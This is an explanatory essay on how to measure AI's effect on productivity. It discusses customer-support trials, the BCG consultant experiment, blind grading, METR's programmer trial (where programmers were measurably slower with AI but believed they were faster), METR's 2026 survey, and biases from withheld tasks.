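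One explanation is that the assistant passes on the habits of the best workers, whose chats it was trained on. The text of the chats partly supports this. After adoption, the similarity between the messages of high- and low-skilled workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, and the low-skilled workers changed their writing more. Changes in what customers were asking about could also have affected the text. The explanation also fits the finding that the assistant helped most where a worker lacked experience. It shortened chats by about 15% on the topics the worker had met least often, compared with 10% on those they had met most.

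The assistant sometimes crashed for a few minutes to a few hours, and these outages showed how workers who were used to it performed without it. Their chats during outages were still 15% to 25% shorter than before adoption, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions rather than merely copying them. An outage one month after adoption showed little benefit, but the benefit grew over the following months. It appeared mainly among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

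This seems to be good news about learning, and contrasts with the lower quiz scores that Shen and Tamkin found among programmers with an assistant. But the evidence is thin. Outages were rare, and different kinds of questions may have come in during them. The company also didn't record whether individual chats ended in a solution, so the test measures only speed. The estimated benefit is larger with the assistant broken than with it working (10% to 15%), which hints that the outage estimates are noisy.

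If the learning is real, measuring uplift by taking the tool away understates how much the tool has helped workers, because they keep part of the benefit. The comparison would still correctly measure what they lose on the day the tool is removed.

### Faster chats, happier customers and the same problems

A later trial from the Chinese company Alibaba assigned workers at random, which the GPT-3 study did not do. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 people with less than a year in the job who handled refunds, returns and similar problems on the shopping platform Taobao. For four weeks in January and February 2024, a random 49% of them had an assistant that used Alibaba's Qwen models. It drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. The two groups handled about 2.56 million chats.

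On an average day, a worker with access used the suggestions in 29% of chats. Ni and colleagues therefore estimate both the effect of having access and the effect of using the assistant in every chat, with random assignment as the instrument for the second estimate.

| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | 8.2% less | 32.3% less |
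| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | 1.1% less | 4.2% less |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Customers giving a 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers back with the same problem within three days | 38% | None detected | None detected |

The assistant made diagnosis a third faster but shortened chats by only 1%, mostly because it is used for a small part of the job. Identifying the problem takes 36 of the chat's 466 seconds, so even a tool that made diagnosis instant would shorten the chat by less than 8%, unless it also helped later on. The assistant did help a little later on, as workers who used it also replied faster at the end of the chat, when it no longer offered suggestions.

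The measure in the last row of the table is the closest to what the customer wants, and it didn't change. Ni and colleagues think this is because the assistant didn't change which solutions Alibaba lets its workers offer. A customer who isn't entitled to a refund may get a quicker and more pleasant refusal. That still has some value, since customers gave better ratings and had less to do, writing shorter messages and uploading fewer pictures. But only about 15% of chats received a rating, and a company that looked only at ratings would wrongly conclude that it was solving more problems.

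The trial also suggests that AI might make the best workers worse. Access lowered ratings by 0.28 points among the fifth of workers with the highest earlier ratings and raised them by 0.81 among the lowest fifth. The decline among top workers is consistent with their small losses in the GPT-3 study, but the sizes of the effects are hard to believe. If the fourth group's insignificant effect is counted as zero, the five groups' effects average about 0.16 points, almost four times the overall effect of 0.042. Both figures can be right only if the groups that gained little or whose ratings fell contributed far more of the data.

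Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Somebody who got unusually bad ratings one month will probably do better the next, with or without AI. Comparing each group with its own control group removes this drift, but the paper's main equations assume a single time trend for all workers, which can leave some of it in. The best workers' customers were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem, which is harder to attribute to ratings. But only one of the five groups showed a significant result, and five independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time.

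Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant interrupts the routines of people who are already good at handling several chats at once. When the best workers used it, they spent about 24% longer in other chats before returning to a customer, though the evidence is fairly weak (p < 0.1). Half of these absences were spent in the opening stage of another customer's chat, where the assistant was offering suggestions.

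### Judging consultants' work

To study consultants, researchers had to create both the tasks and the measure. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of its consulting staff. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

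About half of the consultants did 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company that wanted a product for a neglected market. They had to come up with ideas, plan the launch and write the marketing text. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, reports in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, completed them 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The journal version of the study, published in 2026, puts the quality gain at 32%. As in customer support, the weaker performers gained more.

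The other half received one case, which the researchers had picked because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. The consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. Details in the interviews changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. About 84% of the consultants without AI made the right recommendation, compared with between 60% and 70% of those with AI, an average difference of 19 percentage points.

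The "jagged frontier" of the title refers to this contrast. Two tasks can look equally difficult to a consultant and still fall on opposite sides of what the AI can do. The study tested GPT-4 in 2023, and published trials of consultants with newer models are hard to find, so we can't assume that a current system would fail the same case. The result still matters for study design, because the researchers' choice of tasks determined whether AI helped. Combining the two results into an overall effect would require knowing how often each kind of task comes up in a consultant's week.

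Even on the misleading case alone, the result depends on the measure. Suppose that 84% of recommendations are right without AI and 65% with it, and that AI cuts the time by a quarter. A firm that counted correct recommendations per hour would see a gain of about 3% (0.65/0.75 = 0.87, against 0.84), but it would also produce nearly three times as many wrong ones per hour (0.35/0.75 = 0.47, against 0.16). Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a wrong recommendation harms the client.

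In the same experiment, graders gave higher marks to the written recommendations of consultants who had used AI, even when the recommendations were incorrect. If researchers had relied on those marks alone, they would have reported that AI improved the work.

### How blind grading works

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) is a clear example of how to grade work fairly. Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, and asked each to do two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, a random half got access to ChatGPT. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time on average, and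 their grades were 18% higher.

The graders have to be blind to which work used AI, because their opinions about AI would otherwise affect the marks. A grader who thinks of AI writing as shallow will judge it more harshly than an enthusiast will. Grading the first task as well gives a baseline for each person, so researchers don't credit the tool when one group happens to contain better writers.

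Having several graders score each piece also helps, because graders disagree and averaging their scores reduces the error. Suppose that real differences in quality between pieces have a variance of 1 and that one grader's error adds another 1, for a total of 2. Averaging the scores of three independent graders reduces the error variance to 1/3 and the total to 1.33. The number of participants a trial needs is proportional to this total, so the two extra graders reduce the number needed by a third. Averaging doesn't reduce errors the graders share, such as a tendency to overrate fluent prose.

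Blinding may also fail, because experienced readers can often guess which texts came from a chatbot, especially when dozens share a structure and tone. Researchers can check for this by asking graders to guess the source of each piece after marking it. If the graders do much better than chance, their marks may reflect how they feel about AI.

### Scales, deadlines and invented work

Percentage changes in grades need more caution than percentage changes in time, because the bottom of a grading scale is arbitrary, while zero minutes means no time. If the average mark rises from 4 to 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 10, that is a 40% improvement. If the same scale ran from 0 to 9, the marks would be 3 and 4.6, a 53% improvement, although the work is the same. Researchers often give the difference in standard deviations instead. This doesn't depend on the numbering, but it does depend on how much the participants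 differ, so the same improvement looks larger in a group of similar people than in a mixed one. Neither figure measures how much the better report is worth to anyone.

A time limit can make a gain in speed look like a gain in quality. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write without AI and 30 with it, and the finished versions are equally good. With no limit, a trial would show a 2x speed-up and no difference in quality. With a 30-minute limit, everyone uses the full time, so the trial would show no difference in speed, but the people without AI would hand in half a report and graders would mark it down. Both results reflect the same benefit, so adding them together would count it twice. Time limits can also hide harm, because a consultant who has to finish within an hour has little chance to discover that the AI misread an interview. At work, a colleague might notice the mistake the next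 morning.

Invented tasks tend to favor AI for a more basic reason. To make the task fair, researchers put everything a participant needs into the instructions, which is also everything a chatbot needs. In ordinary consulting, much of the relevant information is in people's heads or in a conversation from last month, and someone has to know it matters before typing it into a prompt. Nobody depends on the result of an invented task either, so a grader who spends a few minutes on a launch plan can judge whether it is clear and sensible but can't find out whether the shoes would sell.

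Bias can also run the other way, because participants may be new to the tool or have no chance to use it for the parts of their job where it helps most. The support studies avoid most of these problems because they used real customers and weeks or months of ordinary work, but they can measure only what the company records.

### 187 ways to measure a programmer's productivity

Programming has elements of both jobs, since some of its output is easy to count and much of it needs judgment. Researchers haven't settled on what to measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. In each of the review's two groups of studies, a typical paper used five measures.

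Time was the most common outcome category, but even studies that measured time can be hard to compare. Some researchers timed tasks directly. Others asked programmers to estimate a percentage, rate their agreement with a statement or describe their experience in an interview. Some measured how long a pull request waited for approval, and others measured how long it took to be merged, which comes later. One study found that pull requests took significantly longer to merge but that more of them were merged on time.

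Being able to choose the outcome also makes it easier for researchers to find the result they hope for. If AI has no effect and a study tests five independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 outcomes, it is 64%. Researchers can prevent this by naming the main outcome before collecting data, as long as readers check that the published paper uses the same one.

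Studies are even less consistent in how they treat the circumstances that might explain why their results disagree. Wittig and colleagues reviewed the 27 papers that explicitly set out to study productivity and found 44 factors discussed as possible influences on the results, such as experience or task difficulty. Twelve of the papers discussed none. Almost half of the factors (21) appeared in a single paper, the METR trial by Becker and colleagues, one of the few with a negative main result. Perhaps researchers look harder for explanations when a result surprises them than when they welcome it.

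Wittig and colleagues then sorted 167 individual results from these papers by direction and by type of evidence.

| Type of evidence | Results | Positive | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What programmers perceived | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective measures | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% |
| Tendencies described by the researchers | 54 | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| Statistical tests | 76 | 54% | 32% | 13% |

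The remaining results are mixed or, in the lower half of the table, come from studies that reported what share of people gave each answer. The table counts only the direction of each result, so a gain of 2% counts the same as a gain of 50%, and a paper with many outcomes counts many times. Wittig and colleagues call their comparisons exploratory for that reason. The table can't show how much AI helps, but it suggests that programmers' own reports are more favorable than measurements of their work.

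Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires. Many record whether people agree with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees might mean that the tool made no difference or that it slowed them down, and the form gives them no way to indicate which.

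## Comparing measured speed with what participants believe

Wittig and colleagues pooled results from many studies, so part of the gap they found between perceived and measured productivity could come from differences between the studies. METR's early 2025 trial avoids that problem because Becker and colleagues timed the work of 16 programmers and asked the same programmers how AI had changed their speed. On average, the programmers thought AI had made them faster, although they had worked more slowly with it.

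### From task list to coin flip

The participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and participants had worked on them for five years. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

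Each programmer began by listing work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, split where possible into tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, and rated their experience with that kind of task. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task, which resulted in AI being allowed on 136 tasks and not allowed on 110.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, programmers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and an agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. They usually ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among Anthropic's best models. On the other tasks, they couldn't even use autocompletion based on a language model, but they could still use search engines.

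Participants did the tasks in whatever order they preferred, usually recording their screens, and submitted the result for the project's normal review. For each task they noted how long they actively worked before review and how long they spent on changes afterwards. The total therefore includes time spent fixing AI mistakes that a reviewer caught. METR considered paying a bonus for each finished task but decided this would tempt people to split up their work or lower their standards.

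### Forecasts as a measure of difficulty

A trial with 246 tasks, some of which take minutes and others hours, has a lot of chance variation to deal with. Becker and colleagues reduced it by using the programmers' own forecasts in a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if AI was allowed, as decided by a coin flip, and 0 if it wasn't. Because the equation is in logarithms, e^β is the time ratio. The trial's estimate of 19% more time corresponds to a β of about 0.174, since e^0.174 = 1.19.

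With the forecast term, the regression compares tasks of similar expected length. Suppose a programmer forecasts an hour for each of two tasks, then takes 70 minutes on the one without AI and 83 on the one with it. The task with AI took 1.19 times as long. The forecasts don't need to be accurate. If people always underestimate by a third, the error is the same for both groups and ends up in α. Since everyone made the forecasts before the coin flip, its result couldn't influence them.

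The adjustment mattered because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. Their average forecast time without AI was 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the other group. A simple comparison of average times would show that tasks took 34% longer with AI. The regression lowers this to 19%, and other versions of it give similar results.

METR's interval of 2% to 39% implies a standard error of about 0.079 on the logarithmic scale, so an estimated slowdown had to reach about 17% to be statistically significant. The 19% estimate is just above that threshold and, like other barely significant results from small trials, may exaggerate the true effect.

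### Expected and measured

Before the trial ended, METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The forecasters received a description of the design, the projects and the participants' experience and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer.

| | Change in time | Time ratio | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 0.61 | 1.64x |
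| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 0.62 | 1.61x |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 0.76 | 1.32x |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 0.80 | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more | 1.19 | 0.84x |

None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. At least one economist did, but overshot badly with a prediction of 82% more time.

The programmers hardly changed their minds after dozens of hours of work. They could generally tell a long task from a short one, since the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. They could also tell to some extent where AI would help. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks for which they expected to save a third of the time or more, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. But they overestimated the time savings almost everywhere.

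The evidence that programmers misjudged AI's effect is much stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The measured effect is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, but about five from the programmers' average belief afterwards, if we treat that average as exact. METR (2025) considered building the main chart around the overestimate for this reason, and because it expected people to misjudge AI's effect in many settings where AI doesn't slow anyone down. It decided against this because it would play down a real result, particularly one in tension with METR's own research on how much agents can do.

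### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues had people label 143 hours of screen recordings in roughly ten-second steps, covering about 29% of the programmers' total working time. After they removed recordings with technical faults, cheating or times that didn't match the programmer's notes, 84 hours from 74 tasks remained.

With AI allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time and waiting took about 4%. Together these took 15 minutes out of every 119, which is not enough to account for the 19 extra minutes. However, the labelers started with shorter recordings, and long tasks may have gone differently.

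The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. Three quarters reported reading every line of AI code they used, and 56% often had to make major changes to it.

### Twenty possible causes

Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and subgroup comparisons.

| Likely to have contributed | Unclear | Unlikely |
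|---|---|---|
| Too much optimism about AI | Overusing AI because of the experiment | Unfamiliar code editor |
| Programmers who knew the code very well | Unrepresentative tasks | Cheating, or ignoring AI |
| Large, complicated projects | Doing more than the task required | Unfinished tasks |
| Unreliable AI output | Order in which people did tasks | The way of measuring time |
| Knowledge that nobody had written down | Choosing ease over speed | The choice of regression |
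| | Worse first drafts | Outdated models |
| | Below-average skill with AI | |
| | Waiting for AI | |
| | Not getting the best out of the models | |

A revised version of the paper by Becker and colleagues lists 21 factors and classifies ten of them as unclear. The classifications in both versions are tentative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

The first factor in the table explains how a slowdown was possible. Nobody had to use AI, and a programmer who noticed it wasting time could have stopped using it. If everyone had judged this correctly and cared only about speed, being allowed to use AI might not have helped them, but it shouldn't have made them slower. But people who believe that a tool saves them a fifth of their time have no reason to stop using it, so the misjudgment may have been a cause of the slowdown.

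Some participants may also have known that AI slowed them down and liked using it anyway. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudging their speed was the only reason. A few said the experiment had led them to use AI in unproductive ways, although those who reported using it normally were also slower with it.

### One participant's weekends

Domenic Denicola took part by working on jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, which he had maintained since 2012. He spent about 31 hours on his tasks over several weekends in March and April 2025.

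His experience illustrates why AI struggled with mature code. When he asked Cursor's agent to write tests, it didn't follow conventions that were obvious from neighboring files. He would have let this pass in a throwaway project, but a million lines of code are hard to maintain without a consistent style. So he corrected the output and refined his instructions until the agent could write three or four usable tests in a row. Then it would go wrong again, and he had to start a new session. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numerical constant that wasn't in the web standard, apparently because older parts of the standard have similar constants.

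He had expected one task with AI to take half an hour and another to take an hour, but each took more than four hours. He wondered whether he had just been unlucky, and whether those tasks would have taken even longer without AI. But he had also misjudged tasks he did without AI, finishing one in 6 minutes when he expected 20 and another in 90 when he expected 60. He concluded that the average over many tasks was a better guide than his impressions of individual ones.

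Denicola sometimes enjoyed working with AI more, especially on repetitive tasks, because getting the agent to do everything became like a game. When he reviewed his notes, he found that he had lost a lot of time to the agent's mistakes, and he wasn't surprised that the work had felt faster than it was. He also said that being recorded kept him from getting distracted. If it helped him concentrate more when he was coding alone than when he was waiting for an agent, the trial made unaided work look faster than it usually is.

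### Objections to the trial

The sample of 16 programmers is small, but the comparison is between tasks, and each programmer worked both with and without AI. About three quarters of the programmers were slower with AI, so the result doesn't depend on one or two of them. Adjusting for lasting differences between programmers also changes the estimate little. The small sample matters more for generalizing to other programmers. METR's confidence interval treats the 246 tasks as independent and accounts for chance in which tasks were assigned to AI, but not for chance in which programmers took part. Another 16 might have responded differently to the same tools.

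Critics have also pointed to the programmers' lack of practice with Cursor. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used this editor, and METR trained them with a half-hour call and occasional tips. A slowdown caused by inexperience should have faded as the programmers learned, but Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who already knew Cursor, and leaving out each programmer's first eight tasks with AI made no clear difference. Denicola had barely used agents before, because his employer, Google, restricts outside AI tools, but he thought Cursor's agent was easy to learn.

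These checks rule out a short learning curve better than a long one. Only one participant had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that person was faster with AI. It may take hundreds of hours to become good at working with an agent. Or someone who has relied on AI for that long may have become slower without it, which would produce the same result. One participant is too few to tell which explanation is right.

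Critics are right that the programmers knew their code unusually well, and Becker and colleagues make the same point. AI slowed them more on tasks they described as very familiar and less on tasks for which they needed documentation. One participant, who had never used a certain feature of the version-control system Git, thought that AI had saved him three hours. The programmers' familiarity with their code limits where the result applies, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong for the people in the trial.

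Unfinished tasks could have biased the measured slowdown. If people abandon hard tasks when they can't use AI, only easy ones remain in that group, and AI looks slower than it is. But programmers left only seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it. Among programmers who completed everything, tasks took 21% longer with AI. Programmers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because a task turned out to be too hard, and told METR that this had nothing to do with AI. For tasks still awaiting review at the end, Becker and colleagues filled in the group's average review time. Under extreme assumptions in either direction, the slowdown varied between 14% and 23%.

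It is harder to check whether people left tasks off the list because they dreaded doing them without AI. Such omissions probably mattered less in early 2025 than in METR's second trial, where many participants admitted to them.

AI could also appear to slow people down if it led them to do larger tasks. People with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, which might mean that they added tests or features they would otherwise have skipped. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code may not do more. People who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks also slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks explained the slowdown.

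The measured times came from the programmers' own notes. For tasks that also had screen recordings, Becker and colleagues calculated a slowdown of 24% from the notes and 25% from the length of the recordings. So people can record fairly accurately how long a task took, even if they are poor judges of how long it would have taken under other conditions.

### What the slowdown doesn't show

The trial measured how the AI tools of early 2025 affected experienced programmers working on large, familiar projects. It doesn't show that AI slowed down most programmers at the time, let alone people in other occupations. Becker and colleagues think AI could well have provided large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

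It also doesn't show that the programmers were getting as much as possible out of the models. A typical request to Cursor generated at most a few thousand tokens (fragments of words), while other methods have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Denicola thought the most promising approach was to run several agents at once on different tasks and review each one's work while the others continued. But he and the other participants mostly worked with a single assistant, and tools for delegating whole tasks were only beginning to appear.

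Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, several generations of models ago, and METR itself thinks programmers were probably getting more of a speed-up by early 2026. The 19% slowdown therefore doesn't measure AI's effect on programming today. Programmers' misjudgment of their speed may have outlasted the slowdown, because better models don't automatically make people better at estimating how fast they would have worked without them.

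### Why people misjudge their speed

The trial wasn't designed to explain the gap. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, IBM's Antonia Davison reports that Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, told her the study doesn't fully address the question. Other researchers have tested parts of an explanation, and the rest is conjecture.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI didn't significantly shorten simple mental tasks overall. Participants predicted that a task would take them 43 seconds with AI, but it took 86. Most of the error in their estimates of time saved came from this prediction, rather than from exaggerating how long they would need alone. Their predictions of effort were correct for tasks done with AI but too high for tasks done alone.

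Practice with AI didn't correct the mistake. People who had used AI in an earlier phase of the experiment were more likely to believe that it saved time than those who had worked alone, and they chose to use it more often afterwards. This resembles the METR trial, where weeks of experience lowered the average estimate of time saved only from 24% to 20%. The causes may differ, though, because predicting how long a one-minute task will take is different from remembering a month of programming.

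One plausible explanation is that people judge time partly by effort. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests that a task can take a long time with AI and still not feel long, because the person does less of the thinking. Earlier research found that pleasantness and mental demands affect how people perceive time, but it didn't test this explanation for AI. The interviews in METR's trial provide mixed support. One programmer said that working with AI took less effort, while another noticed no difference.

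Quentin Anthony, another participant, compared using a language model to pressing a button that has a small chance of solving the whole problem at once. He says people keep pressing it because the alternative is hard work. If so, they may remember the occasional big success better than the many attempts that failed. This is also a conjecture, but researchers could easily test it by asking people to recall individual attempts and comparing their answers with the recordings.

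A simpler difficulty is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so even someone with a perfect sense of time has to guess one of the two durations. Denicola knew that his test-writing task had taken more than four hours with AI, but he couldn't know how long it would have taken without it, and he could still believe that it would have taken even longer.

People don't always overestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that participants in the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues estimated a gain of about 35%, while the measured reduction in time was 55.8%. The trial's wide confidence interval includes 35%, so they may have been roughly right. Either way, they showed no sign of the large overestimate in METR's trial. The paper attributes the difference to the complexity of the tasks. A programmer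 writing a small web server can see almost immediately whether the code works, whereas mistakes in a large project may not show up for hours. This explanation fits both trials, but they also differed in many other ways.

### METR's survey of 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders or managers. Half of them regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median answers to questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

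METR asked about value in three ways:

- How many months would it have taken you to produce last month's value without AI?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The first and third questions should get matching answers, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced half the value in one, but the answers differed noticeably. Answers to the three questions correlated moderately, but wording alone can determine whether the reported gain is modest or a doubling.

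METR had expected the speed figure to be higher because of Cadillac tasks, and even a few of these can account for most of the answer. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work, the week's output would have taken 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 weeks without it, so they can honestly report a 3.9x speed-up.

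METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leans slightly towards the first explanation but has no measurements of its staff's actual productivity to test it.

The very high answers look doubtful. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of agents' abilities. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought even that person had gained more in quantity than in value.

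METR tried to check the answers by asking how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median was 29% of a month's salary, which seems compatible with a large benefit. But an AI model estimated the salaries, some people offered more than their entire pay, and an employee's willingness to pay is a poor measure of benefits that mostly go to the employer.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire.

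Respondents also estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025, and they expected 2.5x in March 2027. March 2025 fell in the middle of METR's trial, which measured a speed-up of 0.84x. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because the survey covered different people, many of whom probably worked on smaller or less familiar projects, and asked about value rather than speed. But 1.3x is close to what the programmers in the trial believed about their own speed-up, which they forecast at 1.32x and later estimated at 1.25x. If METR had only surveyed those 16 people, it would have had no reason to suspect a slowdown.

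The rise from 1.3x to 2x in a year is therefore hard to interpret. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the growth is real even though both levels are too high. But respondents gave both figures in the same survey, and anyone who feels AI has improved enormously may remember last year's tools as worse than they were. They may also have kept the figures in a sensible order because the questions appeared together. METR wants to measure the trend by asking the same people again in later years.

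### Satisfied without saving much time

Some workers report much smaller gains. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. While 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Saving an hour in a 40-hour week is a speed-up of less than 1.03x. METR's median respondent claimed a threefold speed-up, equivalent to doing 120 hours of work in the same week.

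Differences in tools and jobs must explain some of this contrast between Copilot users at a bank and Claude Code users at a start-up. The answer options matter too. At BNY Mellon, the highest option was "2+ hours per week", so an engineer who saved 15 hours had to choose the same answer as one who saved two. The lowest was "No time savings", so engineers couldn't report that Copilot had slowed them down. A survey with these options couldn't have detected the slowdown in METR's trial or the gains in METR's survey.

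Satisfaction was a poor measure of time saved. The correlation between engineers' answers on the two was 0.34, so one explains only about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they saved at most half an hour, and more than 100 were neutral or dissatisfied despite saving over two hours.

Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 developers to find out what else they valued. Some liked being able to solve a problem without searching the web or interrupting a colleague. Others talked about frustration, how easily colleagues could review the code, or whether they were still learning and felt responsible for their work. These are good reasons to like or dislike a tool, and a company may want to know them, but it can't use them to estimate how much sooner a project will be finished.

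### Using self-reports sensibly

Surveys work best when they ask people about things they can observe. Programmers in METR's trial kept accurate notes of how long each task took, but few people can say reliably how long their month would have taken without AI, which they need to estimate to report an overall speed-up. A survey that collects forecasts before the work starts, along with task times, gives researchers something to compare later.

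The question should specify whether it is about old tasks, new tasks or value. The answer options should extend far enough in both directions and let people say that AI slowed them down. METR also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity inside a company, because they may be less attached to their own impressions. Nobody has yet shown that their estimates are more accurate.

Participants' estimates of how much AI helps them are more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating the total effect. The programmers in the trial expected the most help on the tasks where AI slowed them the least, so a team could reasonably use such forecasts to decide where to try a new tool first. It makes sense to check claims of tenfold gains against the finished work, as METR did.

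No standard correction converts a believed speedup into a measured one. The programmers in METR's trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25/0.84). We can't divide the 3x from the later survey by 1.5 to get a real speedup of 2x, because the people, the tools and the question had all changed. In the Copilot trial, participants' estimate was already cautious, and the same correction would have made it less accurate. Polls of AI companies' own staff, such as those Anthropic publishes, have no standard correction either.

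A company can work out how much to correct its employees' estimates of their speed-up from AI by timing a random sample of their work and comparing the result with what they believed. If its tasks vary about as much as those in METR's trial did after adjusting for forecasts, roughly 40 tasks with AI and 40 without would be enough to detect a speed-up of 1.5x. The employees would have to be willing to do half of those tasks without AI.

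## Running a trial when people will not work without AI

By late 2025, many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI. METR found this when it repeated its trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. It collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories from 57 experienced open-source programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The 47 newcomers came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. As before, participants described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it.

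| | Change in time | Interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| New programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR (2026) considers the results unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing from the data.

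### Missing people and missing tasks

A growing share of programmers told METR they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour and on tasks they had chosen themselves. The first trial had paid $150 an hour. METR thinks the lower pay put some people off, but that higher expectations of AI mattered more. Because pay and expectations changed at the same time, the number of refusals is a poor measure of how much more programmers had come to value the tools.

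Even among those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

Random assignment can't correct for this, because people withhold the tasks before they can be randomized. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. On seven of them AI barely helps, and the time ratio is 0.95. On the other three it is 0.3, and the programmer withholds those. A perfectly run trial of the remaining seven would show that AI saves 5% of the time. But all ten tasks would take 7 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.3 = 7.55 hours with AI, so the true saving is 24.5%. The measured speed-up would be 1.05x, when the real one is 1.32x.

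More generally, if w is the share of work withheld, measured in hours without AI, then

true time ratio = (1 − w) × ratio on submitted tasks + w × ratio on withheld tasks

Nobody knows w, the share of work withheld. METR's 30% to 50% is the share of people who withheld any. METR believes that the problem affects only a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias, but even a small share of withheld work can matter if the gains on it are extreme. If the new programmers withheld a tenth of their work, and AI would have cut every 20 hours of that work to two, their true ratio would be 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.874, a saving of nearly 13% instead of 4%.

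The figures of two hours and 20 hours are a programmer's guesses, and in METR's first trial such guesses were far too optimistic. People withhold the tasks on which they *expect* AI to help most. Their expectations are somewhat informative, so the gains on withheld tasks are probably above average, but perhaps not as large as people expect.

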